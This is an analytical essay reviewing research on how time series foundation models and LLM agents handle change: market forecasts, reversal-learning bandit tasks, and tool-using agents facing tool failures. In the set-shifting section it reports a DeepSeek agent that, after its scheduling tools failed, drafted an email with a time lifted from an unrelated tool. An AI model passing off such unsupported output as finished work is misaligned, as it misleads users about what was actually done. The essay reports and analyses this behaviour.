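|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Independent uniform noise | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random walk | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Constant level with sudden jumps | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.04 | at most 1 |

All three models forecast values close to the centre of the series when given pure noise. Their forecasts for a random walk were fairly close to the right rule, and forecasting the historical mean would have given about twice their error. The same network can therefore forecast one series as fixed noise and another as a random walk, depending on its input.

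The small excess on random walks may be reasonable when the process is unknown. A walk of 208 steps closely resembles a series that slowly returns to its mean, and a model that allows for both should move its forecast slightly towards the mean. The 14% excess for Chronos-2 on series with jumps is harder to justify, because a forecast that moves towards the historical mean after a jump goes part of the way back to the old level. None of the models received the timing of jumps in advance, though such information had improved TabPFN's forecasts around policy changes.

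Chronos-2 had mixed results on trends. On straight lines, its error was only about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean. On exponential growth, its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value, and the actual values were on average 31% further from the historical mean than its forecasts. Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned it on exponential series alone, which improved several error measures by more than half, so its original weakness on these series came at least partly from its training data. Fine-tuning on all the processes together brought only small gains, and the researchers suspect a limit in the architecture.

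They report a general bias towards the mean. On trends and cycles, between 66% and 80% of forecasts, depending on the model, fell on the same side of the actual value as the historical mean, compared with an ideal of 50%. But this measure counts errors regardless of size. Chronos-2's forecasts fell short of a straight line 98% of the time, almost always by a negligible amount.

The training loss can also pull forecasts towards the middle, as it did for the small regression networks that hedged before a possible change. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Chronos, which assigns probabilities to small ranges of values, with Chronos-Bolt, which trains on a quantile loss. It finds that losses like Chronos-Bolt's pull forecasts more strongly towards the mean or median. A forecast near the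 mean may therefore reflect uncertainty about a jump rather than a prediction that the series will return to its mean.

### Copying from the context

A model can also forecast by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and repeating what followed it. *Context parroting* (Zhang, 2025) reports that pretrained models often do this, and that a simple program that does nothing but copy was better than the leading models at predicting chaotic systems, turbulence, coupled oscillators and heart recordings. The paper links the strategy to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy its continuation.

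Copying earlier steps relies on the rules staying the same, so that similar situations have similar continuations. It works well for a physical system that keeps returning to similar states. On a random walk, copied steps only add noise because they are independent of the future steps. The squared error is therefore twice that of repeating the last value, and with Gaussian steps the absolute error is 1.41 times as large. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto scored 1.02 to 1.09 in the table, so they did not simply copy earlier steps when forecasting random walks.

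Pretrained forecasting models would sometimes have done better by copying past values more. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) compared pretrained models with a rule that repeats the last full season, such as the last 24 hours of hourly data. The rule had lower errors than every pretrained model on every dataset and at all three forecast lengths, which ranged from 30 to 336 steps. These were early models, and their successors may do better.

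### Tests on market prices

Market prices are a hard test because they are close to a random walk. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, fixed an analysis plan in advance and tested five pretrained models on futures contracts for two US share indexes. The models forecast 5 to 120 minutes ahead from four versions of the data. None of the 160 combinations of model, data version, horizon and market beat a forecast of no change. With ordinary prices as input, the models' errors were 2% to 15% higher than the no-change forecast's.

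Much of the error came from forecasting moves that were too large. When Upadhyay gave each real one-minute return a random sign, which removes any pattern in direction, the models still forecast moves of about the same size as before. Rescaling each set of forecasts in hindsight brought the best errors roughly level with those of the no-change forecast, but the rescaled forecasts contained almost no information about direction. The models seem to assume more predictable movement than the markets contain.

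To check that the models could find a pattern if one existed, Upadhyay made each one-minute move go in the same direction as the previous move 80% of the time. Five minutes ahead, nearly all the models had errors 2% to 5% below those of the no-change forecast, while a forecaster that knew the rule had errors 7% to 9% below. Thirty minutes ahead, knowing the rule reduced errors by about 1%, because this kind of persistence fades within minutes. The two models tested at that horizon had errors 7% to 12% above those of the no-change forecast.

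The study also shows that a common type of score can reward a false belief in mean reversion. Upadhyay tested a rule that always forecasts a return to the average of the last 400 minutes. Its 30-minute forecasts had an average within-day rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual moves. When the signs were random, so that there was nothing to predict, the correlation was still 0.33.

The reason is that the day's average includes prices from after the early forecasts. A price that is high compared with that average tends to have lower prices after it, even in a random walk. If the forecast is simply minus the current price, and each of n forecasts a day covers the next step, the expected covariance within a day is

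σ²(n − 1)/(2n),

where σ² is the variance of one step. A correct test of a random walk should give zero, but with 12 forecasts a day this gives 0.46σ². When Upadhyay pooled the forecasts from all days, the rule's correlation was about −0.03.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) reports more favourable results from forecasting the daily returns of five US stocks over 20 business days. Pretrained models won eight of ten comparisons with networks trained on each stock separately. Compared with a forecast of zero return, only two results were statistically significant, without a correction for the number of tests. Chronos had 9% less error on Amazon's stock, and Moirai 2.0 had 23% less on Google's. The best models for Apple and JPMorgan did 3% to 5% worse than the zero forecast.

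The 23% gain is hard to believe. According to the paper, the predictable share of the variance in daily returns is typically below 1%, which would reduce absolute error by only about 0.5% if returns were Gaussian. A 23% reduction would require about 40% of the variance to be predictable. An unusual test period or a calculation error is a more likely explanation.

Models that aren't pretrained can have the same difficulty. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) found that four methods based on decision trees failed to beat the random walk for the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. The choice of training data may matter, however. According to Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) found that pretrained models did worse than standard methods at forecasting stock returns, but that training them from scratch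 on financial data closed much of the gap.

### One history and no ideal forecast

A real series happens only once. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 values but perhaps only two or three major breaks, so a model can do well or badly around them by luck. Small effects are hard to detect even with many forecasts. In Upadhyay's data with a planted rule, a forecaster given the rule rarely passed the tests with 2,000 forecasts if moves repeated the previous move's direction less than about 60% of the time.

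The values to be forecast may also be in the training data. A model trained on what followed a crash could appear to have recognised the break from the earlier values. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this contamination and recommends test data from after the end of training. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses newly collected data for this reason. Chen and colleagues removed the company names, which helps, but a model could still recognise a well-known run of monthly index returns from the numbers alone. Upadhyay compared errors from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found no sign of memorisation. For example, Chronos's error was 1.086 times that of the no-change forecast before the cutoff and 1.084 times after it.

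Comparisons with simple rules can also show that a model's forecasts could be better, but not that they are the best possible. A model that consistently does worse than repeating the last value could have improved by doing the same, since it had that value. But a model that only matches this rule may have found everything predictable in the series, or may have missed a pattern that the rule also misses. Without an ideal forecast for comparison, the size of the model's errors can't show whether it forgets too quickly or too slowly.

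## Choice experiments in which the rewards reverse

Unlike a forecaster, an agent gets no evidence about options it isn't using. Suppose option A wins 60% of the time and option B 40%, and B then improves to 80% unannounced. A's results don't change, so an agent that always chooses A will never find out. Trying B on every tenth trial loses an average of 0.02 wins per trial while B is worse, and gives five new results on B within 50 trials of the change. Trying B on every fiftieth trial loses a fifth as many wins but takes 250 trials to give the same evidence. Li and Hsieh (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, call this the trade-off between exploration and detection delay. Their method combines a change detector with exploration that tapers off, and doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance.

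Reversal learning is a simpler task that psychologists have long used to study how people adapt. One of two options usually wins and the other usually loses, until they swap. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* explains that because only one option can be better at a time, a loss on one is also evidence for the other. An agent can therefore notice a reversal without testing the option it has abandoned.

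### Two planets with changing odds

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave this task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. According to the prompt, each visit to one of two planets, E and V, would win or lose 100 gold coins, and the planet more likely to win might change several times. The model saw its full record of choices and outcomes and had to answer with a single letter. Each run lasted 250 trials, and each model completed 200 runs under each of two conditions.

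The task had three hidden states. The chances of winning on planets E and V were 80% and 20% in the first, 50% each in the second, and 20% and 80% in the third. A state ended once the agent had picked the better planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials if it hadn't. In the 50% state, this rule treated the planet that had most recently been worse as the better one. The fixed schedule cycled through the states in order, while the random schedule was equally likely to move to either of the other two.

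In the table, the lose-shift rate is how often the agent changed planets right after a loss. Perseveration is how many trials in a row the agent kept choosing the previously better planet after a switch. Regret is the expected loss in the first 20 trials after a switch, or until the state ended.

| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
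| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
| People | separate experiment | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

Each of the three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that all three adapt rigidly, but for different reasons. They attribute DeepSeek's rigidity mainly to learning very little from losses, and Gemini's more to exaggerating the difference in value between the planets. GPT-5.2 falls between the two.

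For comparison, choosing by coin flip would win 125 times on average, and an agent that always knew the state could win about 175 times. An agent that never left its first planet would win about 100 to 115 times, because a state lasts the full 16 trials when the agent is on the wrong planet but ends sooner when it is on the right one. Under the fixed schedule, Gemini did about as well as coin flipping and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse.

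DeepSeek's 84 wins are fewer than an agent would get by never switching planets. Each choice of the worse planet adds 60 coins to the published regret, although the true expected loss is 120 coins because a win and a loss differ by 200. DeepSeek's regret of 812 coins therefore corresponds to about 13.5 wrong choices in a state that lasts at most 16 trials. These figures fit an agent that eventually switches, but so late that the planet it leaves is about to become the better one.

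### Why the random schedule raised perseveration but lowered regret

Under the random schedule, all three models persevered for longer, yet they had less regret and won more often. Wang and colleagues take the longer perseveration as a sign that the models become more committed when changes are unpredictable. But the order of the states could produce both results without any change in the models' behaviour.

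In the fixed cycle, each uneven state favours the planet that was worse in the previous uneven state. Under the random schedule, the state with E ahead leads to the state with V ahead half the time and to the even state otherwise. The even state is equally likely to lead back to E or on to V, so about a quarter of the time the next uneven state favours the same planet as before. An agent that stays with that planet has no regret, but every trial it stays still counts as perseveration.

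If a quarter of Gemini's switches had caused no regret and the rest had caused as much as under the fixed schedule, its average regret would have been 303 coins; the actual figure was 317. The same calculation gives 344 for GPT-5.2, whose actual average was 369. The calculation doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose regret fell much further, probably because the fixed schedule had suited its slow switching badly.

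The perseveration scores also fit this explanation. Gemini's average would rise from 7.2 to 10.1 if it chose the old favourite about 18 times in a row whenever that planet was best again. No state lasts longer than 16 trials, but the count evidently continues into later states, since DeepSeek's averages also exceed 16. After a return to the old favourite, the count would include the trials on which staying was right and the trials the model took to react to the next reversal.

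### How many losses should change a choice

A low lose-shift rate isn't necessarily a fault, because even the better planet gives a loss one time in five. In a version of the task with no even state, an agent that is 95% sure it is on the better planet has odds of 19 to 1. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so each loss divides those odds by four.

| Losses in a row | Odds that this is the better planet | Probability |
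|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |

This agent should stay after one loss and, barely, after two. The table leaves out the chance that the planets swap between trials. With a 5% chance of a swap after each trial, the probability after two losses drops to 49%, so the agent should switch.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a similar calculation in a game about locked chests. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but some chests have changed and need a hammer. If 5% have changed, the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. If 30% have changed, one failure raises it to 68%. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%. An agent that chooses the hammer only 57% of the time after two failures, to match the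 probability that the lock has changed, does worse than one that always chooses it then.

But an agent that is less than 80% sure should switch after a single loss, and in the planet task it will often be that unsure. By a rough calculation for the version without an even state, an ideal agent would switch after about 40% of its losses if the planets swapped every 20 trials on average, and after about 55% if they swapped every 10. People switched after 50% of their losses, which is within this range. Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched about half as often as they should have, and DeepSeek hardly ever switched.

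Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning rule to the choices. The rule keeps a value for each planet and moves the chosen planet's value a fixed fraction of the way towards each outcome, as a Kalman filter does once its gain has settled. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the fraction, called the learning rate, can differ between wins and losses. The agent tends to choose the planet with the higher value. Suppose its current planet has a value of 0.6, the average outcome at an 80% chance of winning, and the other planet has a value of zero. With the learning rates fitted under the random schedule, the current planet's value falls below zero after two losses in a row for Gemini, four for GPT-5.2 and sixteen for DeepSeek, compared with one loss at the rate fitted to people.

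By this measure, Gemini is close to the ideal agent and people switch too soon. Wang and colleagues caution against taking the rates literally, and the rates change when the rule also updates the planet that the agent didn't choose. But under both calculations, "rigid" seems to describe DeepSeek-V3.2 fairly and to exaggerate the problem in the other two.

Under the random schedule, Gemini won 136.1 times on average and people won 137.4, although people switched after losses more than twice as often. Some of those switches were probably random, since under the fitted rule people's choices follow their learned values much less consistently than the models' choices do. Random switching raises the lose-shift rate but doesn't help an agent notice reversals.

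### Where the human figures come from

Wang and colleagues took their human data from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), in which people chose between a circle and a square online. The three states, the rule for ending a state and the 250 trials were the same. Participants also knew that the better shape might change and that it would sometimes lose. Each win or loss changed their bonus by five cents.

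The comparison favours people in one respect, because Schaaf and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the better shape less than 55% of the time. DeepSeek chose the better planet far less than 55% of the time under the fixed schedule, so a person who played like it would have been excluded. The study kept 47 of the 154 people who completed the first session, but many of the others were left out because they did not return for the second session five weeks later.

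The methods section doesn't give the order of the states, so it is unclear which of the two schedules to use when comparing Gemini with people. Gemini's win total is close to people's under one schedule and about 11 lower under the other.

### Fixed rewards and equal options

An agent that rarely switches should do well when nothing changes. An earlier study, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a choice between two planets with fixed odds of reward. The prompt did not mention change.

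In one version, each planet had a 25% chance of giving a reward. With the least random sampling settings, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of its runs. It usually began with the planet named first and stayed there after an early reward. People divided their choices about evenly. The models still collected about 25 rewards in 100 trials, as any policy would when the odds are equal.

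In the other version, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the same settings, the models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials. Wang and colleagues criticise them for rarely checking the other planet again, but there is little to gain from checking again when the odds are fixed. The models' best average rewards were between 72.7 and 74.2, and the highest expected reward for any policy is 75.

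The main danger is committing early to the wrong option. DeepSeek's average of 95% and its uncertainty are about what we would expect if one run in twenty had stayed on the worse planet throughout. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two others. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

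After a loss, DeepSeek switched options about 2% of the time when the odds were fixed, and less than 4% of the time when the odds reversed and the prompt warned of the reversal. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but the similar rates suggest that the warning had little effect on its choices.

### Rewards that drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared language models with people on one task with fixed rewards and one with drifting rewards. The fixed task had two options and lasted ten rounds. The drifting task had four options and lasted 300 rounds, with each option's average reward changing as

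next average = 0.9836 × present average + 0.0164 × 50 + noise.

After 60 rounds, an option's average keeps only about 37% of its original distance from 50, and random movements have also shifted it. An option that was poor early on may therefore be the best one later, and an agent can find this out only by trying that option again.

The researchers separated random exploration, which means choosing inconsistently, from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because its value is uncertain. Their fitted rule represents directed exploration as a bonus for uncertainty. In the fixed task, even models that answered directly had about as little regret as people, but in the drifting task they did much worse. The fitted bonus was negative for every model, so the models avoided the options with the most uncertain values. They also chose more randomly than people.

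The timing of the models' choices suggests that they initially treated the rewards as fixed. The models chose the option with the best average so far most often at around round 50 and less often after that, whereas people chose it at a fairly steady rate. A standard algorithm that assumes fixed rewards had a similar early peak.

In both tasks, the models were poor at choosing when to try something else. "Rigid" doesn't describe these results well, because choosing at random is nearly the opposite of sticking with one option. The results come from only 15 runs per model and prompt, and the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are now well out of date.

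### What thinking changes

In the drifting task, asking models to think aloud, or using reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, greatly reduced regret, and some models came close to people's results. Reasoning also made the uncertainty bonus less negative, though never positive. In the fixed task, reasoning raised directed exploration to the human level or above.

In the game with four buttons, too, extended reasoning helped more with using evidence than with gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports that extended reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices of what to sample by only 3.0 points. Every language model lost more from poor sampling choices than people did.

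Models may also write that they will explore and then not do it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces. The strength of this stated intention was unrelated to two of three measures of how much the model actually explored, and only weakly related to the third. Giving the model a tool that estimated uncertainty made all three relationships positive.

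For tasks with fixed rewards, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) likewise found reasoning models the most promising at exploiting what they had learned. Language models were useful for exploration when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. Planets called E and V have no such descriptions for a model to use.

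Wang and colleagues allowed only one letter per answer in their reversal task and didn't compare levels of reasoning, so their results can't show whether reasoning would make the same models detect a reversal sooner.

### A model trained on people's choices

A model can be good at predicting when people will switch options and still fail to switch when it makes the choices itself. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on people's choices in 160 experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested it on two options, one with an 80% chance of a reward and the other with a 20% chance. The two chances swapped after trial 50.

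The prediction test used choices simulated by a standard learning rule, and Centaur predicted these better than the Llama model it was built from. Each model then played 32 games itself. After the reversal, Centaur's choices shifted only weakly, while Llama's reversed more clearly. In some games Centaur kept choosing the same option to the end.

Repetition can explain this. If a player repeats the previous choice 90% of the time, a program that always gives a repeat 90% probability has an average log loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. It is wrong when the player switches, but its next prediction follows the player's new choice. When the program plays for itself, it follows its own last choice instead, and rewards and losses never affect what it does.

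This is one way the same model could appear to adapt quickly in a prediction test but slowly in a choice test. It may partly explain why models that seemed to forget coin flips within a few steps can keep choosing a losing option.

In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) found an even more extreme case in Minitaur, the small version of Centaur. In ten games with several reversals each, Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials. The probability it gave that option varied between 56% and 93%, but the test always took the most probable option, so this variation didn't affect the choices. If the test had sampled from those probabilities instead, Minitaur would have chosen the other option on between 7% and 44% of trials. Always taking the most probable option can therefore make a model look more rigid.

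### Newer models and newer tests

Developers have released successors to the models in the planet study. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* used DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and the November 2026 tests of coin forecasts included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The three-loss calculation holds for any model, but the measured rates describe only the versions tested.

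Hou's benchmark, published in November 2026, includes several small models built to return a quick decision without written reasoning. Three of them, Jev, Intern-Decision and Nox, adapted well to reversals. They chose the new best option 37%, 42% and 55% of the time in the first five trials after a change, and 85%, 91% and 83% of the time by trials 15 to 19. General-purpose Llama and Qwen models of similar size reached only about 55%.

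The benchmark also includes a card-sorting test in which the player must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. Seven open models were right 25% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 50% for people. On a smaller set of 74 decisions, Claude models with adaptive thinking were right 64% to 66% of the time, while the open models were right 19% to 43% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models gave their answers in different ways, but it suggests some current models can follow a changing rule when they think first.

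The card test also confirms that a model can make few perseveration errors and still perform poorly. A model called Laya repeated an outdated rule on only 15% of trials, compared with 29% for Llama and 17% for random guessing, but it was right less often than Llama.

Feedback without noise makes the decision easier. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) asked people and models to answer "left" or "right" to four nonsense words. Occasionally, all four correct answers flipped at once. Since a correct answer always earned a reward, a single failure meant that the rules had changed. A player who understood this could immediately answer the other three words correctly.

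Some models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in some sessions, though in a smaller share of sessions than people. In the successful sessions, models were right on the trial after the first error about 80% of the time, and people were right more than 90% of the time. Those figures are bound to be high, because Zeng and Wang used the same trial to decide which sessions counted as successful. The difference in the share of successful sessions is better evidence. Larger open models also succeeded more often than smaller ones.

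A harder test requires the model to learn the pattern of the changes. In one environment of *LatentGym* (2026), the best of five buttons alternates between red and purple from one task to the next. In a published sample run of ten tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a hint about the structure but explored all the buttons in the same way each time, without referring to earlier winners. It scored zero on two of the tasks. An agent that had learned the alternation could have pressed the right button first. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) studies hidden changes in agents' choices between tools.

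## Tool-using agents: chance failure or lasting change

When a tool call fails, it makes sense for an agent to repeat the call if the failure was bad luck, and to switch to another tool or stop if the tool no longer works. Suppose a working tool fails 10% of the time by chance and has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking before each call, after which it always fails. If the tool worked on the previous call and now fails once, the probability that it has broken is about 5%. A second failure in a row raises this to 36%, and a third to 85%. An agent that knew these rates would usually retry at least once before giving up on the tool.

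The error message can make the decision easier. If a broken tool is 20 times as likely as a working one to return a particular message, a single failure with that message raises the probability of a break from 5% to about 50%. The timing of retries also matters, because the calculation treats chance failures as independent. A real outage may last several minutes, so five failed retries within a second may be little more informative than one.

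### When the working tools change without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, by Ye Ziwei, tests a simpler case in which one failure is conclusive. Language models scheduled meetings through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a record of the session. The models had three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot, all of which took the same inputs. At any given time, the tools in one group always succeeded and the other ten always failed without explanation. The tools' names and descriptions did not indicate which group was working.

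Each run lasted 90 turns, with a new request on every turn. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three branches. Group A worked again in the first, group B kept working in the second, and group C, which had never worked before, started working in the third. After another 25 turns, Ye split each of the two branches with a change into three again. The branch without a change is a control, since all three branches share the same history up to the split. Each of the four main models completed 16 runs.

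A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the supporting tools the request needs, and avoids forbidden actions such as sending an email. The table gives completion rates for turns 41 to 65, just after the first split.

| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
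| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Compared with the control, the move to group C lowered completion by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 41 for Gemini. The control matters especially for Gemini, which failed a fifth of the turns even when nothing changed. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had no trouble going back to group A, so they could still use a group that had stopped working earlier. In a smaller, six-run test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of turns after the move to group C.

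Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, takes the working group's share of all slot-finding calls in the period after each possible change and multiplies these shares together. An agent that calls all three groups once on every turn would complete every turn, but the working group's share would be one third in each period, so the agent's accuracy after two periods would be only 1/9. A low accuracy can therefore come from failed tasks or just from unnecessary calls.

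In the pattern that Ye calls concentration, an agent commits to one group and keeps calling it after it stops working, as DeepSeek often did. In the pattern called retention, an agent calls the working group along with one or two others, as GPT-5.5 usually did. Retention uses more calls, but it protects the agent against a change it hasn't detected.

In one DeepSeek run, the agent had used group A from the start and ignored both later changes. When its slot-finding calls failed, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning. It then took a time of 1:30 p.m. from the output of a time-zone tool, although the request was for a morning meeting, and drafted the email. Because the agent could produce a plausible email without a working slot finder, the test may overestimate how long agents would keep using a tool if its failure blocked the task completely.

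Some of the failures also weren't perseveration because the agent hadn't settled on group B before the change. Ye counted a run as settled if at least 80% of the slot-finding calls in the five turns before the change went to B. DeepSeek had settled in 12 of its 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the models later missed group C in these runs, they almost always went back to B. MiMo had settled in only two runs, so its main difficulty was finding and keeping a working group.

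An agent may also retain several tool groups because it expects them to provide different information, rather than because it doubts which tools work. In two further sets of tasks, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as complementary sources that each covered part of the information. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when they were described as complementary, but only 1.15 on average when they were described as rivals.

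Clearer error messages stating that failed tools were temporarily unavailable hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, though these tests had only four or five runs per model. Ye concludes that sparse feedback alone doesn't explain the rigidity. But "temporarily" suggests that the tool will soon work again, which is a reason to go back to it. A message that the tool was permanently unavailable would be a better test.

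### Reuse what worked, switch after a failure

Ye also tried instructing the agent in the prompt to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Neither model missed the working group any more after a move to group C. The instruction hardly helped the two weaker models, with MiMo going from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32.

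GPT-5.5 improved less than its score gain implies, because it already completed most of its turns without the instruction. Much of its low score came from calling extra groups, which the instruction forbade. DeepSeek's improvement is more useful, because without the instruction DeepSeek missed group C on more than a third of turns.

The rule works well in this test because every failure means that the agent is using the wrong group. Ye leaves tools that fail at random to future work, and for such tools the same rule can do harm. Suppose one tool always succeeds 90% of the time and another 70% of the time, and neither ever changes. An agent following the rule leaves the better tool after 10% of its calls and the worse tool after 30%. If w is the long-run share of calls to the worse tool, the moves in each direction must balance:

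0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.3 × w,

so w is 0.25. The agent makes a quarter of its calls to the worse tool and succeeds 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% of the time. It would have succeeded 90% of the time by ignoring every failure.

Waiting for several failures in a row reduces this loss, but it also delays the agent's response when a tool really breaks.

| Failures in a row before switching | Share of calls to the worse tool | Success rate | Failed calls before leaving a dead tool |
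|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 85.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 87.7% | 2 |
| 3 | 4% | 89.1% | 3 |

Waiting for a second failure before switching tools gains about 0.027 successes per call while nothing changes. If the better tool stops working, the extra failed call loses an average of 0.7 successes, because the other tool would have worked 70% of the time. By this rough comparison, waiting is worthwhile if the better tool stops working less than about once in 26 calls. In Ye's test, the working group could change every 25 turns and chance failures never occurred, so switching at once was clearly right. An instruction tuned on that test could make an agent perform worse with ordinary, slightly unreliable tools.

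### Transient and permanent errors

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) separates temporary from lasting failures. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, such as tools for booking flights and converting currencies. In the transient condition, a tool fails on its first call and works on the next. In the permanent condition, it never works, and the agent must find another way to finish the task, or stop and report the problem if there is none. Both kinds of failure can be explicit, where the tool returns an error code, or implicit, where it returns a normal-looking answer with wrong content, such as a negative price.

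With a prompt that warned of possible failures, nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient failures but only 38% of explicit permanent ones. An agent that retried after every error would produce a similar gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the agents confused the two kinds of failure. The error codes already distinguish transient failures, with codes such as 503 (service unavailable), from permanent ones, with codes such as 404 (not found) or 410 (removed). Permanent failures are also harder to recover from, because repeating the call once isn't enough.

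Comparing different kinds of task helps to separate these explanations. The table shows how often two of the models recovered from explicit failures, with the same warning in the prompt.

| What the task allows | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, transient | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, permanent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, transient | Claude Sonnet 4.6, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other route, so the agent must stop | 97% | 45% | 93% | 26% |
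| A direct substitute | 88% | 73% | 90% | 61% |
| Other routes with several steps | 95% | 41% | 98% | 35% |
| Several branches with their own alternatives | 82% | 33% | 82% | 34% |

DeepSeek recovered from 73% of permanent failures when a direct substitute was available and from 45% or fewer otherwise. The permanent error codes are of the same kind in every row, so they should be about equally easy to recognise. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in replanning or stopping, rather than in recognising that the tool is permanently unavailable. In one failed example, a tool failed permanently and the agent kept calling later tools that depended on it.

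Implicit failures were much harder. Average recovery fell to about 28% when the fault was transient and 18% when it was permanent. An agent that accepts a wrong answer as a success receives no evidence of a fault, so even a perfect rule for counting failures would not help. The warning helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 6% of the tasks with an implicit transient fault under the standard prompt and 28% with the warning, but 77% when no tool failed.

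Some agents give up too soon instead. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 failures by one trained model after transient errors. In 53% of them, the model made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In nearly all the others, it made no further call and often suggested trying again later. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that rejecting one call in ten at random noticeably lowered performance.

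With rate limits, the agent's own calls can cause the failure. The tool still works, but retrying immediately may prolong the problem. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in simulated services. Agents passed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits. Some gave up after hitting a rate limit when they should have waited and tried again.

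### Random timeouts and tools that swap names

A test should ideally include chance failures and lasting changes both separately and together. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) does this with 28 simulated tools with meaningless names, so an agent has to discover what each one does. Each episode has five tasks. In one condition, 15% of valid calls return a timeout. In another, seven of the names move to different tools before each new task. A third condition limits the number of steps for parts of a task, and a final one combines all three.

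Toh and colleagues report that the average share of fully completed episodes fell from 93% to 3% under the combined conditions. Most of that drop came from hiding the tools' names rather than from change, as hiding the names alone reduced the average across 15 models to 32%. Adding only timeouts lowered it further to 26%, and adding only name changes lowered it to 23%. The strongest models coped well with either one alone. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in both of these conditions, but none when all the difficulties occurred together.

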